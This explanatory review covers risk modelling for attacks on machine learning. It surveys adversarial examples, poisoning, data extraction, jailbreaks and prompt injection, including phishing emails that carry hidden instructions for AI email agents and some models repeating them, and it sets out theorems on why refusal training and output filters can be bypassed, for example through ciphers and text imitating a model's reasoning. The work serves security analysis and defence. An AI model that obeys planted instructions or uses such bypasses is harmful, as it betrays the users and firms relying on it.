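# Risk modelling for attacks on machine learning when the theory is incomplete

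## Attacks, risk models and the missing theory

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, chatbots and the vision systems of self-driving cars all work this way. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine learning system fail, leak information or act against its owner's wishes. Researchers have studied such attacks for about twenty years.

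An organisation that depends on a machine learning system needs some idea of how much harm attacks will do to it. Banks and nuclear engineers assess such harm with a risk model, which is a structured account of how harm could come about, with estimates of how likely and how severe it is. The same structure is easy to apply to attacks on machine learning, but the estimates are hard to make because no theory yet predicts which attacks are possible, how often they will succeed or how well a defence will hold.

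### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the most widely studied attacks into a few families. The best known is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly, often in ways people can't perceive, to make a model misclassify it. Altered images have caused vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles to swerve into the opposite lane.

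Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the finished model misbehaves. Spam filters were an early target because they learn from incoming mail, including the spammer's. Researchers showed in 2008 that an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless.

Other attackers want information. A model can memorize passages of its training data word for word, and an attacker who can only query the model can sometimes extract them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, some of them containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

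Developers train the language models behind chatbots to refuse certain requests, and these refusals became a new target for attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion jailbroke several leading safety-trained models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with simple attacks that they adapted to each model.

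In a jailbreak the attacker talks to the model directly, whereas in prompt injection the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model then follows them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a single crafted email extract private data without the user clicking on anything. To do this, the attack got past several separate safeguards.

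Criminals have since begun using the idea. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that in October 2026 the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual lure for people. In the same month another firm, Sublime Security, caught a campaign of fake invoices for around $88,000 each. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the fraudsters wrote the visible text for financial controllers and a hidden instruction for any email agent that might read the message first. Sublime tested the message on several models. Some never showed the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it.

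These families overlap. "Extraction" describes what the attacker gets and "prompt injection" describes how the attacker gets in, so EchoLeak belongs under both. In a risk model, this overlap can lead an analyst to count one danger twice, or to assume that someone else's category covers it.

### Threat models

A claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) measure a system's security relative to the goals and capabilities of the adversaries it should withstand. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

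Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker wants, can do and knows. The attacker may want to stop a system from working, make it produce outputs of the attacker's choice, or expose private information. For generative models they add misuse, meaning attempts to get round the restrictions that developers put on a model. The attacker might control some of the training data, the model, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or might only be able to send queries and read the answers. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows next to nothing and uses the same interface as everyone else. White-box assumptions are very strong, but researchers make them to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

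Small changes in these assumptions matter a great deal. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a network intrusion detection system. An insider who can inspect the detection model is strictly stronger than an eavesdropper who sees only network traffic, and a defence that stops the eavesdropper may do nothing against the insider.

Suppose a firm's AI assistant reads email from outside and pays invoices. A reasonable threat model might assume that the attacker wants a payment, knows that the firm uses an assistant but not which model or filters, and can send as many emails as they like. It might also assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the training data, the weights or the firm's own software. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If the firm's supplier built the assistant on a model that had already been poisoned, the last assumption is false and any risk estimate that relies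 on it is too low.

### Attempts, chance of success, loss

A threat model contains no probabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat risk modelling as two jobs that belong together: scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. For a single scenario, the simplest estimate is a product of three numbers:

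expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

This is the core of FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), one of the most established quantitative methods in cybersecurity. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". In FAIR, threat event frequency is the number of attempts, and susceptibility is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying them gives the loss event frequency. The loss has a direct part, such as stolen money and staff time, and a secondary part that arises when customers, regulators or investors react.

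Analysts can split the factors further. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers have the opportunity to act and whether they choose to, which depends on the gain they expect, the effort and the risk of getting caught. Susceptibility depends on whether an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. In FAIR, analysts can stop at whatever level the data will support, and enter ranges or distributions instead of single figures.

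Suppose the firm's assistant saves $500,000 a year in staff time. It receives 2,000 hostile messages a year, and each success costs the firm $5,000. If 0.1% of the messages succeed, the firm should expect two losses a year:

2,000 × 0.001 × $5,000 = $10,000

That is a trivial price for the saving. If 3% succeed, the firm should expect sixty:

2,000 × 0.03 × $5,000 = $300,000

The assistant still pays for itself, but most of the benefit has gone, and at 5% the expected loss swallows the saving entirely.

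The figures are invented, and $5,000 is a low estimate of the firm's loss per successful attack. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million scam emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments for nearly $50,000 each time. Those emails targeted people, not AI assistants, but they give an idea of the scale of invoice fraud. At $50,000 per success, the assistant would stop paying for itself at a success rate of 0.5%. The $5,000 estimate therefore only makes sense if the firm caps what the assistant can pay or usually gets its money back.

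### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Even a firm that knew the success rate exactly could not know next year's loss in advance. If the rate is 3% and each message succeeds or fails independently, the expected number of successes is 60, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6. In roughly two years out of three, the loss would be within about $38,000 of $300,000. At a rate of 0.1%, about one year in seven would pass with no loss. Specialists call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and no amount of research into the assistant would remove it.

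Uncertainty about whether the rate is 0.1% or 3% is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge. There is a fact about how the assistant responds to a given set of messages, and the firm does not know it. Expected losses at the two rates differ by $290,000 a year, far more than losses would vary by chance from year to year at either rate. A firm that gave the two rates equal weight would budget $155,000, which is badly wrong whichever rate is true.

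Touzet and colleagues argue that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Developers fit a model's billions of parameters to data rather than designing its inner workings piece by piece, and then have to try to find out what they have made. Even after observing a model in a laboratory, they cannot be certain how it will behave elsewhere.

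### What a full theory would supply

A full theory of attacks would fill four gaps in the firm's calculation. It would list every type of attack, so the firm could be sure it had not left out a scenario. It would give the chance of success as a function of the attacker's effort, so the firm could work out how likely an attacker with a thousand dollars, or a month to spare, would be to succeed. It would guarantee an upper limit on the success rate against a defence, even for new messages. It would also describe how failures are correlated.

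The last of these is easy to overlook because it leaves the expected loss unchanged. Suppose all 2,000 messages rely on the same trick, with a 3% chance that it works on the assistant every time and a 97% chance that it never works. The expected loss is still $300,000, but the firm will lose either $10 million or nothing. The same problem arises with defences. Two filters that each miss one attack in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand if their errors are independent, but one in a hundred if they miss the same attacks.

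FAIR has no substitute for any of this. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard built on FAIR, offers two ways to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. The first is to count the share of past attempts that caused a loss, but a new assistant has no record of attempts, and attackers may change their methods once it has one. The second is to compare the attacker's capability with the strength of the controls. The standard likens this strength to that of a rope, which an engineer can state in pounds per square inch whatever weight is hanging from it, and concedes that information security has no scale as well defined. Passwords come close, since an analyst can estimate what share of attackers would fail to crack one of a given length, but nobody has an equivalent unit for a language model's resistance to a persuasive email.

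The Open Group also assumes that the risk factors are independent. That is doubtful here because attackers, as FAIR describes them, weigh effort against gain. If word spreads that the assistant is easy to fool, the success rate and the number of attempts will rise together. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) calls FAIR "ideal" for security scenarios that include adversarial machine learning. FAIR is a good way to lay out the problem, but anyone can enter values for its factors, and the calculation runs the same way whether those values were measured or guessed.

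Machine learning has a mathematical theory, but its standard guarantees don't cover attacks. The usual result, as Papernot and colleagues explain, is that given enough training examples, a learned model's expected error will, with probability at least 1 − δ, come within a small margin ε of the lowest that its class of models can achieve. This holds only if the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data, and an attacker aims to supply data that do not. The guarantee also covers only average error, so a model can score almost perfectly on a test and still be wrong on rare inputs, which an attacker can search for.

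### The comparison with cryptography

Of all the branches of security, cryptography comes closest to having the theory that is missing for attacks on machine learning. Cryptographers state security as the work needed to break a system. In one common definition, a scheme is (*t*, *ε*)-secure if no attacker who uses at most *t* units of computation can break it with probability greater than *ε*. For a cipher with a 128-bit key, an attacker who guesses keys one after another has a *t*/2¹²⁸ chance of finding the right one after *t* guesses, which gives the chance of success as a function of effort. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

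The line is true only if no attack on the cipher does much better than guessing, which is an assumption. Other schemes rely on the assumed difficulty of a mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. The proof then shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem. Experts may be wrong about how hard the problem is, but the assumption is explicit and mathematicians can test it directly. When somebody finds a faster way to solve the problem, users can work out which systems it affects and how much longer their keys need to be. The proofs apply only to the attacker in the threat model, which does not include a thief who copies the key from a laptop.

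A firm that buys a filter against prompt injection gets nothing like this. The seller can report what share of attacks the filter stopped in a test, but nobody knows how much extra work an attacker would need to get past it, or which assumption would make it worthless if it failed. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a page that advertises such protection, acknowledges that there is "no complete technical solution" and describes prompt injection as a risk to manage.

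### NIST's open question

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues wrote that the understanding of these weaknesses was still at an early stage, and reported a broad call for a science of security in machine learning. By July 2024 Vassilev and colleagues had counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject since 2021. Yet they wrote in NIST's report of March 2025 that many tasks still lack theoretically secure algorithms, which makes the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. New defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack that their designers did not foresee, and papers that test defences under different assumptions are hard to compare. Some mathematicians have also proved that certain kinds of complete protection are impossible.

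Vassilev and colleagues still see value in testing, because attacking a system before release can close off many routes and make a successful attack take more effort than most attackers are willing or able to give. They advise organisations that trust models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond such testing. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, which they say depends on the use, and they explicitly leave aside how organisations should decide whether to develop or use AI systems, given what is known about attacks and the limits of defences. The firm with the invoice assistant still has to make that decision. It can measure the saving, but the attack success rate might be 0.1% or 3%.

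## Competing explanations of why attacks work

A theory that predicted attacks would have to start from their cause. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen causes since 2014, when they first noticed that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network, but they have not agreed on one. Most of the work is on image classifiers, because attacks on them are the easiest to define precisely.

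### The formal definition

Let f(x) be the class that a classifier assigns to an input x. If the input is an image, x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker adds a perturbation δ whose size, ‖δ‖, stays within a limit ε small enough that a person would still see the same thing. The attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

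Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in several ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

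The definition above compares the new prediction with the old one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives two alternatives, which compare the new prediction with the true class of either the original or the altered input. All three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is small. They differ when the classifier was wrong about the original input, or when the perturbation is large enough to change the true class, for example from cat to dog.

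An explanation of adversarial examples has to cover more than their existence. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list several other facts that need explaining. The perturbations look like noise, and those made for one model often fool another. Training a network on attacks, which is the main defence, takes a lot of computation and lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary images. Transfer between models matters a great deal in a risk model because it lets attackers practise on a model of their own.

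### The early explanations

In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that attacks work because networks behave almost linearly. A linear function multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. The total rises by about 96 times the average size of a weight, although each value changes by only about 3% of its range. If networks were close to linear around each image, an attacker could find the best perturbation in one step. In practice, attacks that take many small steps and recompute the direction each time do better, which Salvatore and colleagues take as a sign that networks are nonlinear even very close to an image.

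Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued in 2016 that linearity was not enough to explain the attacks, and proposed an explanation based on the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches from one class to another. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A tilted boundary can separate the training images correctly and still run very close to them along a direction in which they hardly vary, so successful perturbations should follow such directions. This does not explain why training puts the boundary there.

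Other researchers proposed that attacks work by moving an image off the data manifold, the small part of the space of all possible pixel values that natural images occupy. All the training examples lie on the manifold, so training doesn't determine how the network behaves elsewhere. If so, adversarial inputs should look statistically unusual, and in 2018 Xingjun Ma and colleagues used a measure of local dimension to tell them from normal ones. A year later, however, David Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold as well.

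Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the vulnerability comes from the data. Some patterns in images predict the class but are imperceptible to people and easy to alter, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. To test this, they altered images so that a network would assign them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. This would also explain why attacks transfer between models, because models trained on similar data would pick up the same fragile patterns.

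The data cannot be the only cause, though. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that several kinds of network with random weights also have adversarial examples, even though they have learned nothing from data. Trained networks may still be vulnerable for a different reason than random ones.

In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation, based on an artificial task in which a network had to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres. In a high-dimensional space, nearly every point lies close to any region that takes up a fair share of the space. A network that misclassifies a small share of points can therefore have an error close to almost every point it classifies correctly. Mathematicians have used this idea to prove that adversarial examples are inevitable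 under certain assumptions.

### Larger images

If high dimension explains why attacks work, attacks should get easier as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this with photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to the program that made them. They shrank each image to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, which changed the number of dimensions but not the content. They trained 192 networks, covering four designs with and without three kinds of defence, and found the smallest distortion that let 90% of attacks succeed.

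Attacks got easier as the images grew. For the most robust network at each size, the distortion per pixel needed for an attack (measured as mean squared error) fell by a factor of about 6 on the food pictures and more than 20 on the AI-generated pictures between the smallest size and the largest. Targeted attacks needed somewhat more distortion than untargeted ones, but the gap narrowed at larger sizes.

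As the food images got larger, the L2 norm of the perturbations grew from about 2.0 to about 5.2, but each pixel changed less because the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest. Larger images therefore help an attacker whose changes must be invisible, but not one with a fixed L2 budget.

The trend does not confirm the geometric theorems either, which typically assume that the images in each class are spread fairly smoothly over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as dimensions are added. When they put these volumes into one of the best-known theorems, its lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example fell below zero, so it guarantees nothing for such images. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks causes the trend.

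### Regions that fill the input space

Salvatore and colleagues also attribute the success of attacks to high dimension, but in the network's categories rather than its inputs. The category "cat", for example, is the set of all possible inputs that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. If this set stretches in almost every direction, it fills much of the space, and any picture of a dog or a truck will be close to an input in the set.

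To map such a region, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until the network was more than 90% confident. They repeated this many times and estimated in how many directions the resulting samples varied. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If all the variance lies along one direction, d is 1, and if it is equal in every direction, d is D.

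A standard network classified 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. Its regions had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while natural images of a single class have about 10 by the same measure. The paper's headline figure of 20 for natural images comes from a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, which gives at least 500 for the network. The gap was even wider on ImageNet, which contains larger photographs. There, a standard network's regions had over 130,000 dimensions and natural classes had about 20. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had equally large regions, and its region for a string of gibberish was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

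The theory predicts that more robust networks have regions of lower dimension, and that those regions lie further from any given point. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio fell to about 250, which is still about 25 times the figure for natural images. For a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the samples looked like horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

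This shows that robustness and low dimension go together, but not which one causes the other. Nobody had trained these networks to have small regions. A network that resists perturbations has to keep its "cat" region away from pictures of dogs, so training for robustness might shrink the regions as a side effect. The sampling method may also exaggerate the contrast. When a network is easy to fool, the search ends close to the noise it started from, so the samples stay as scattered as that noise.

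Salvatore and colleagues also offer a simplified mathematical model in which the region is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum, the expected squared distance from a random point to it falls from about 500 to about 50. The model reproduces the direction of the effect but not its size, because an attack within the usual CIFAR-10 limit can cover a squared distance of only about 3 (3,072 × (8/255)²).

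### Superposition

Geometry of this kind explains little about what happens inside a network. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that networks are left open to attack by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Many researchers think that networks represent features, such as fur or wheels, as directions in the space of their internal activations. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold more features if their directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are present in any one image.

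Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 other features. If an attacker raises one of these features by 0.1, the dog signal rises by 0.01, which is too little to change the network's output. If the attacker raises all 100 by 0.1, the dog signal rises by 1, perhaps as much as a real dog would raise it. The combined change would look like noise to a person, because the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "dog".

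Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability on toy networks trained to reconstruct 100 features from 20 neurons. Making features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. In the reverse test, training the networks on attacks reduced superposition. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

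The evidence from a real network is weaker. Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could vary only its robustness. They compared versions trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the first one's activations using a few features at a time. The approximation was more accurate for the more robust versions, as expected if their features overlap less. However, this measures overlap only indirectly, and some other difference between the versions could explain the result, though the researchers could not think of one.

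Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a stricter test by calculating in advance which perturbation should work best. In their toy networks, the attacks that a standard search found closely matched the predicted direction (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When they gave a network enough dimensions to keep every class separate, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They could also explain why attacks transfer between separately trained networks. Strong correlations in the training data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way, and 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another, compared with 5% when the data had no such correlations.

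The theory did less well on image classifiers that had more dimensions in which to represent the classes. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns was 0.89 when the network had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

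The main counter-evidence comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025). If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network on attacks should always reduce superposition. They found that the effect depends on how hard the task is for a network of a given size. In small networks, this training cut the number of features by as much as 60% on ten-class tasks but sometimes doubled it on two-class tasks. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost up to half the features in its early layers and gained up to four times as many in its deep ones. These results may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's, because their ResNet18 was trained on ImageNet, a much harder task on which we would expect a reduction if the same pattern held. The two teams also measured superposition differently. Still, robustness clearly does not require less superposition in every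 case.

### Language models

All of these explanations rely on a small δ, and text has no obvious equivalent. One word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a jailbreak may be long and readable. Researchers understand the cause of prompt injection better, partly because it resembles an older problem in computer security.

A language model reads a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), which an application typically builds by joining the developer's instructions to the data the task requires. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that nothing prevents an attacker from putting instructions in that data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers slip database commands into ordinary input. Programmers solved that problem by fixing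 the structure of the command before adding the user's input. This works because SQL, unlike natural language, has a strict grammar that separates commands from data.

Developers tag each part of the stream with its source, such as the user or an outside tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. They put identical passages under different tags and trained simple classifiers, or probes, to recognise the tag from a model's internal activations. When they then labelled real user messages as tool output, the style of the text outweighed the tag: across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user.

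In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, 2% succeeded when the injected command registered least strongly as the user's, and 70% when it registered most strongly. Style resembles the fragile patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues. It almost always agrees with the tag in ordinary conversations, so it is a good guide to who is speaking until someone has a reason to fake it.

The same confusion can cause jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models from 2025 that complied with at most 4% of harmful requests when asked directly or with standard jailbreaks. When the request included text that imitated the model's own reasoning, compliance rose to between 17% and more than 80%, depending on the model. Rewriting that text in a different style, while keeping the same argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

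Refusal training makes forbidden answers less likely but cannot rule them out. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the standard formula never makes that probability exactly zero. An attacker who can keep trying may therefore get a forbidden answer even when its probability is very small.

Some theories of why attacks work on image models may also apply to language models. Language models have to represent more things than they have dimensions, as superposition requires. Stevinson and colleagues note that one version of Llama 3 has 4,096 dimensions to represent more than 128,000 tokens, but they tested their theory only on toy networks and image classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues conjecture that, for any next token, exponentially many gibberish texts would make a model produce it. That might explain why strings of nonsense can work as attacks, but not why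 a polite email containing a false instruction can.

### Different causes, different forecasts

Suppose the firm with the invoice assistant has measured an attack success rate of 3%, and its supplier offers a larger model. If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, the larger model has more room for its features and should be safer, unless it learns enough new features to fill the space. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) uses a model from physics to suggest another reason why larger networks are often more robust. In Salvatore and colleagues' explanation, greater size would help only if it shrank the network's regions. If the cause is that instructions and data share one stream, a larger model has the same flaw as a smaller one.

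The explanations also lead to different predictions about training data. If networks rely on fragile patterns, more data of the same kind should do little, since it will contain the same patterns. More varied data should help if networks fail because their training examples cover too little of the input space. Some of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on extra images from image generators, but Salvatore and colleagues consider that consistent with their own theory as well, so it does not show which explanation is right.

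The disagreement affects how to defend against prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* concludes that instructions and data cannot be separated inside the model, so other software has to separate them. Ye and colleagues agree that current models fail at this, and think that training them to recognise known attacks leads to an endless game of "whack-a-mole". But they hope that better design and training could teach a model to track who is speaking. If separation inside the model is impossible, the firm should expect little from the upgrade and spend its money on limiting what the assistant can do. If Ye and colleagues' hope is justified, some future model could sharply reduce the attacks' success rate.

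The firm can express this disagreement in dollars. If the upgrade leaves the rate at 3%, the expected loss stays at $300,000 a year, and if it lowers the rate to 1%, the expected loss falls to $100,000. Until the firm has tested the new model, it has no good reason to budget for the lower figure.

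## What has been proved: limits and guarantees

Researchers can prove things about attacks without agreeing on what causes them. Some theorems set limits on defence by showing that an attack must exist under certain assumptions. Others give guarantees by showing that no attack of a certain type can succeed. The firm with the invoice assistant wants to know whether any of these theorems helps it choose between success rates of 0.1% and 3%.

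### Prompts that defeat refusal training

Refusal training makes forbidden answers rare, but rare may not be enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives to a text, P₋ is the ill-behaved part, and α is that part's weight before any prompt. Training can shrink α, but the theorem assumes α stays above zero. It also assumes that the ill-behaved part behaves badly on average after any prompt, and that the two parts write differently enough that a sentence from the ill-behaved part is, on average, more probable under that part than under the other by at least β on a logarithmic scale.

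Under these assumptions, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. The prompt works like evidence. Each sentence in the style of the ill-behaved part multiplies the odds in favour of that part by roughly e^β, so even a tiny α is soon overcome. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/η) + log 4)

where η is how close the model's behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, must come to that of the ill-behaved part. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 30, the ill-behaved part starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion. With β = 10 and η = 0.1, the formula still gives only 3.4 sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add just 0.7 of a sentence.

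Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of two parts, but nobody can extract these parts from a real model or check that one of them stays bad after every prompt. An attacker can't sample from the bad part, P₋, either, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to be disagreeable. Prompts sampled from this copy made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length they had calculated. This supports the mechanism, although making a model disagreeable is probably easier than getting it to comply with the requests that developers work hardest to block.

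A risk modeller can conclude that successful refusal training does not justify setting the jailbreak success rate to zero. The theorem provides no information about how many attackers will find a prompt that works.

### Filters

A developer who doesn't trust the model to refuse can filter its output. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that a filter that classifies texts by their meaning cannot catch every forbidden text. The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, such as a cipher, and that an encoded text is as forbidden as the original if the user can decode it.

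Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. Then some cipher turns a forbidden text into a permitted one, and the filter cannot distinguish an innocent answer from an encoded forbidden one. Because the user might know the cipher, the filter has to block the permitted text too. The same argument applies to every other text, so a filter that never lets forbidden content through, encoded or not, must block everything.

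This standard is very strict, because under some cipher even the word "yes" stands for a whole forbidden manual. A user who has that cipher already has the manual, since the codebook contains it. The argument is more convincing for simple ciphers, such as moving every letter three places along the alphabet, which contain none of the forbidden content. Models make mistakes with complicated ciphers, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with a code interpreter could run them exactly. They also describe users who request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, which defeats any filter that checks one output at a time.

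Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a similar limit for prompt filters. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. They hide the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to write but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. Only the model runs long enough to open it. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist.

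Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. The theorem doesn't imply that the firm's filter misses any particular share of attacks. Its mechanism is still relevant because companies usually want a filter that needs less computation than the model, and an attacker can exploit anything the model can compute but the filter can't.

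Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply if a provider allows only outputs from an approved list. That restriction would ruin a chatbot, but it might suit an assistant that only chooses between paying an invoice and passing it to a person. An attacker could still trick that assistant into the wrong choice.

### Detecting altered images

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an attack is only slightly easier than withstanding one, even though a detector can reject a suspicious image without working out what it shows. Given a detector that either rejects or correctly classifies every perturbation up to size ε, one can build a classifier that correctly classifies every perturbation up to size ε/2.

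The construction runs the detector on an image and, if the detector rejects it, searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts and uses that image's label. The search must succeed, because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts the original. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

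The search that turns a detector into a classifier would take far too long in practice. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power. Tramèr therefore argues that a claim about a detector should surprise us as much as the matching claim about a classifier. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known classifier trained without extra data managed about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, and many of the 14 failed completely when other researchers retested them. A risk modeller can use the same conversion to decide how far to trust a seller's figures, at least for images. It is less useful for text, because changing a few letters can reverse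 the meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it.

### When adversarial examples are avoidable

Some theorems state that every image classifier must have adversarial examples, but they assume that the images in each class are fairly spread out. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the images in at least one class are concentrated. If a classifier withstands all perturbations with an L2 norm up to ε, except on a share δ of the data, then at least one class must have at least a share 1 − δ of its images in a region whose volume shrinks in proportion to e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions.

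A robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and high-dimensional regions have very little volume that far from their boundaries. Shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves about one part in 25 trillion of its volume.

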